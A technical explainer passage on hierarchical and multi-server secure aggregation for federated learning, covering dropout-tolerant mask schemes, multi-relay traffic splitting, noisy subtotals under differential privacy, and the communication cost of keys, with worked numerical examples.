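If client 4 in the example loses its connection, the remaining keys don't cancel and the server gets 627 instead of 124. *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second round to correct the total, assuming that at least U₀ relays stay online, each with at least V₀ clients.

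1. Each client receives its own mask in advance, along with one coded piece of every client's mask.
2. Clients send their masked inputs, and each relay forwards the sum of those that arrive. The server compiles a list of the clients included and sends it back through the relays.
3. Each remaining client adds up its pieces for the clients on the list and sends the result to its relay.
4. Each relay forwards V₀ of these results. The server uses them to solve for the sum of the masks and subtracts it.

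The smallest example by Li and colleagues has two relays with two clients each. At least one client per relay stays online, and nobody colludes. Each input and each mask consists of two numbers. Client 1's piece of a mask (a, b) is a + b, and client 3's piece is a + 4b. Suppose client 2 drops out and the other three masks add up to (300, 41). Client 1 then sends 341 and client 3 sends 464. The server divides the difference, 123, by 3 to get 41, and subtracts 41 from 341 to get 300. Each client sends one extra number for an input of two.

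In general, each client's second message needs to be only 1/(U₀V₀ − T) times as long as its input. (The printed theorem has V₀ in the numerator, but the scheme and the proof both give 1.) The divisor is U₀V₀ − T because the server may already hold the second messages of T colluding clients, which must not help it unmask anything. The other U₀V₀ − T messages therefore have to carry all the missing information.

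If at least 18 of the 20 relays stay online with at least 45 phones each, and up to 333 phones collude, the divisor is 18 × 45 − 333 = 477. Each phone then sends about 14 extra kilobytes for the 1.66-million-parameter model. Each relay forwards 628 kilobytes in the second round, close to the proven minimum of 605.

The keys add the larger overhead. In this scheme, each phone stores its own mask and 1,000 coded pieces, which together are 3.1 times as long as the update, or about 21 megabytes per round.

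The scheme works only if U₀V₀ is greater than T. Otherwise, the colluding clients could produce enough second-round messages by themselves for any list of clients the server chose. The server could then unmask the totals for two lists that differ by one relay and subtract one from the other. Li and colleagues prove that every scheme has this limit. Their security definition also assumes that late messages eventually arrive, so it covers the kind of leak that made a second mask necessary in the 2017 protocol.

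### Clients linked to several relays

A client connected to n relays can split its traffic among them. Xu, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *On hierarchical secure aggregation against relay and user collusion* that each link, from client to relay and from relay to server, then needs to carry only 1/n of the input's length. The client still sends the full length in total.

The relays can combine parts of different inputs. In a small example without masks, three clients hold the pairs (3, 7), (8, 2) and (0, 5), and each client is connected to two of three relays.

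- Client 1 sends 3 to relay 1 and 7 to relay 2.
- Client 2 sends 8 to relay 3 and 2 − 8 = −6 to relay 2.
- Client 3 sends 5 to relay 3 and 0 − 5 = −5 to relay 1.

The relays' sums are −2, 1 and 13. The server adds −2 and 13 to get 11, the total of the first entries, and adds 1 and 13 to get 14, the total of the second entries. Each link carries one number, although each input has two entries.

If each of the 1,000 phones used two of the 20 relays, each relay would serve 100 phones but send the server 3.3 megabytes instead of 6.7. Each phone's total upload would stay the same.

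Xu and colleagues also allow relays to collude with each other, which the 2024 model doesn't. Their guarantee holds for any colluding group of relays and clients below certain sizes, but they assume the server doesn't collude. Their general scheme needs long keys. For networks in which each client connects to neighbouring relays around a circle, they find the minimum key length and a scheme that achieves it.

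*Multi-Server Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion and Heterogeneous Security Constraints* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers networks with several servers. Each server collects masked messages from its own clients and broadcasts a combined message to the other servers, so that every server learns the total. The keys must therefore hide the inputs from a server that sees both its own clients' individual messages and the other groups' combined messages. The designer can also specify which clients need protection from which groups of colluders, instead of protecting everyone equally.

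### Relays that see noisy subtotals

A relay sometimes needs its own group's subtotal, for example to train a regional model between exchanges with the server. The 2024 paper does not cover this case, and perfect relay security rules it out because the subtotal contains information about the inputs. Noise can limit what the subtotal reveals.

Suppose each phone adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s to its count, and the phones in each group use masks that cancel within the group, so that the relay sees only the noisy subtotal. The noise from m phones has standard deviation s√m. One phone can still shift the subtotal by Δ = 100, so

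μ(m) = Δ / (s√m).

For the same noise per phone, the ratio between a subtotal of 50 and a total of 1,000 is

μ(50) / μ(1,000) = √(1,000/50) = √20 ≈ 4.5.

The μ of a subtotal over 50 phones is therefore 4.5 times that of the total, so the subtotal hides each phone less well. If s = 13.3, which gives the total ε = 1, the subtotal has noise with standard deviation 94, so its μ is 1.06 and its ε is 5.2 at δ = 10⁻⁶. An attacker who knows the other 49 counts and accepts 1% false positives can detect that a phone's count is 100 rather than 0 about 10% of the time, compared with 1.8% from the total.

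The phones can restore ε = 1 for the relay by adding more noise, but this makes the final total less accurate.

| Relays | Phones per relay | ε of a subtotal with noise of 13.3 per phone | Noise per phone for ε = 1 | Resulting noise in the total | Relative to 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 13.3 | 422 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 250 | 2.1 | 26.7 | 844 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 | 42.2 | 1,334 | 3.3% |
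| 20 | 50 | 5.2 | 59.7 | 1,887 | 4.7% |

If the relays forward their subtotals, the privacy guarantee against the server has the same ε as the guarantee against a relay, because each phone's count appears in exactly one subtotal.

Masks that cancel across all 1,000 phones avoid this trade-off. If each phone adds noise of 13.3 and then masks the result with a zero-sum key, ε is 0 for each relay and 1 for the server, and the error stays at 1.1%.

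Perfect relay security also protects phones much better when other phones collude with the relay. A relay that colludes with 49 of its 50 phones can subtract their counts and noise from the noisy subtotal, which leaves the last phone's count with noise of 13.3 and an ε of 63. Under a zero-sum scheme designed for at least 49 colluders, the same relay learns nothing about the last phone.

Noisy subtotals handle a failed relay better than simple zero-sum keys across the whole network. The server can add up the other 19 subtotals and lose only the data from 50 phones. With the zero-sum keys, one failed relay turns the total into a random number, and preventing this takes a second round and longer keys.

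### Repeated rounds and the cost of keys

The bounds cover a single round. A key can hide a count perfectly only once. If client 1 sends 545 in one month and 548 in the next with the same key, its relay learns that the count rose by three. Each round therefore needs fresh keys as long as the update, which comes to 665 megabytes per phone over 100 rounds for the 1.66-million-parameter model.

Even with fresh keys, the server can compare totals from different rounds to isolate a client's contribution. This doesn't violate server security, which is defined on the assumption that the server learns each total. Protecting the totals themselves still requires noise that remains in the sum.

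Most of these results also assume a trusted third party that hands out the keys and, like a noise aggregator, must not pool its records with the relays or the server. In *Optimal Key Rates for Decentralized Secure Aggregation with Arbitrary Collusion*, Li, Zhang and Caire (2025) note that handing out keys adds communication, but they treat it as a one-time step that doesn't affect the limits. If training takes many rounds, that step has to deliver the keys for all of them. Counting it would at least double each phone's traffic, since the key is as long as the message.

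Clients can create the keys themselves, but keeping the guarantee perfect then takes much more communication. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) analyses this for a single server without relays. In its scheme, N clients exchange key material equal to N(N − 1) updates in total before uploading anything. For 1,000 phones and the same model, each phone would send about 6.6 gigabytes to the others for a single round. Any scheme with the same tolerance for dropouts needs at least half that much.

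Clients still need keys when there is no server or relay. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation in Decentralized Networks*, study clients that broadcast their masked inputs to each other so that everyone learns the total. Each client still needs a key as long as its input, and the pool still needs one fewer random number than there are clients. They also note that small groups of clients can agree on shared keys among themselves, which avoids a dedicated key server.

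Practical systems can generate pairwise masks from short seeds, and relays can add up these masks unchanged. Each phone then needs kilobytes of key material instead of gigabytes, but security against the relays and server becomes computational instead of perfect.
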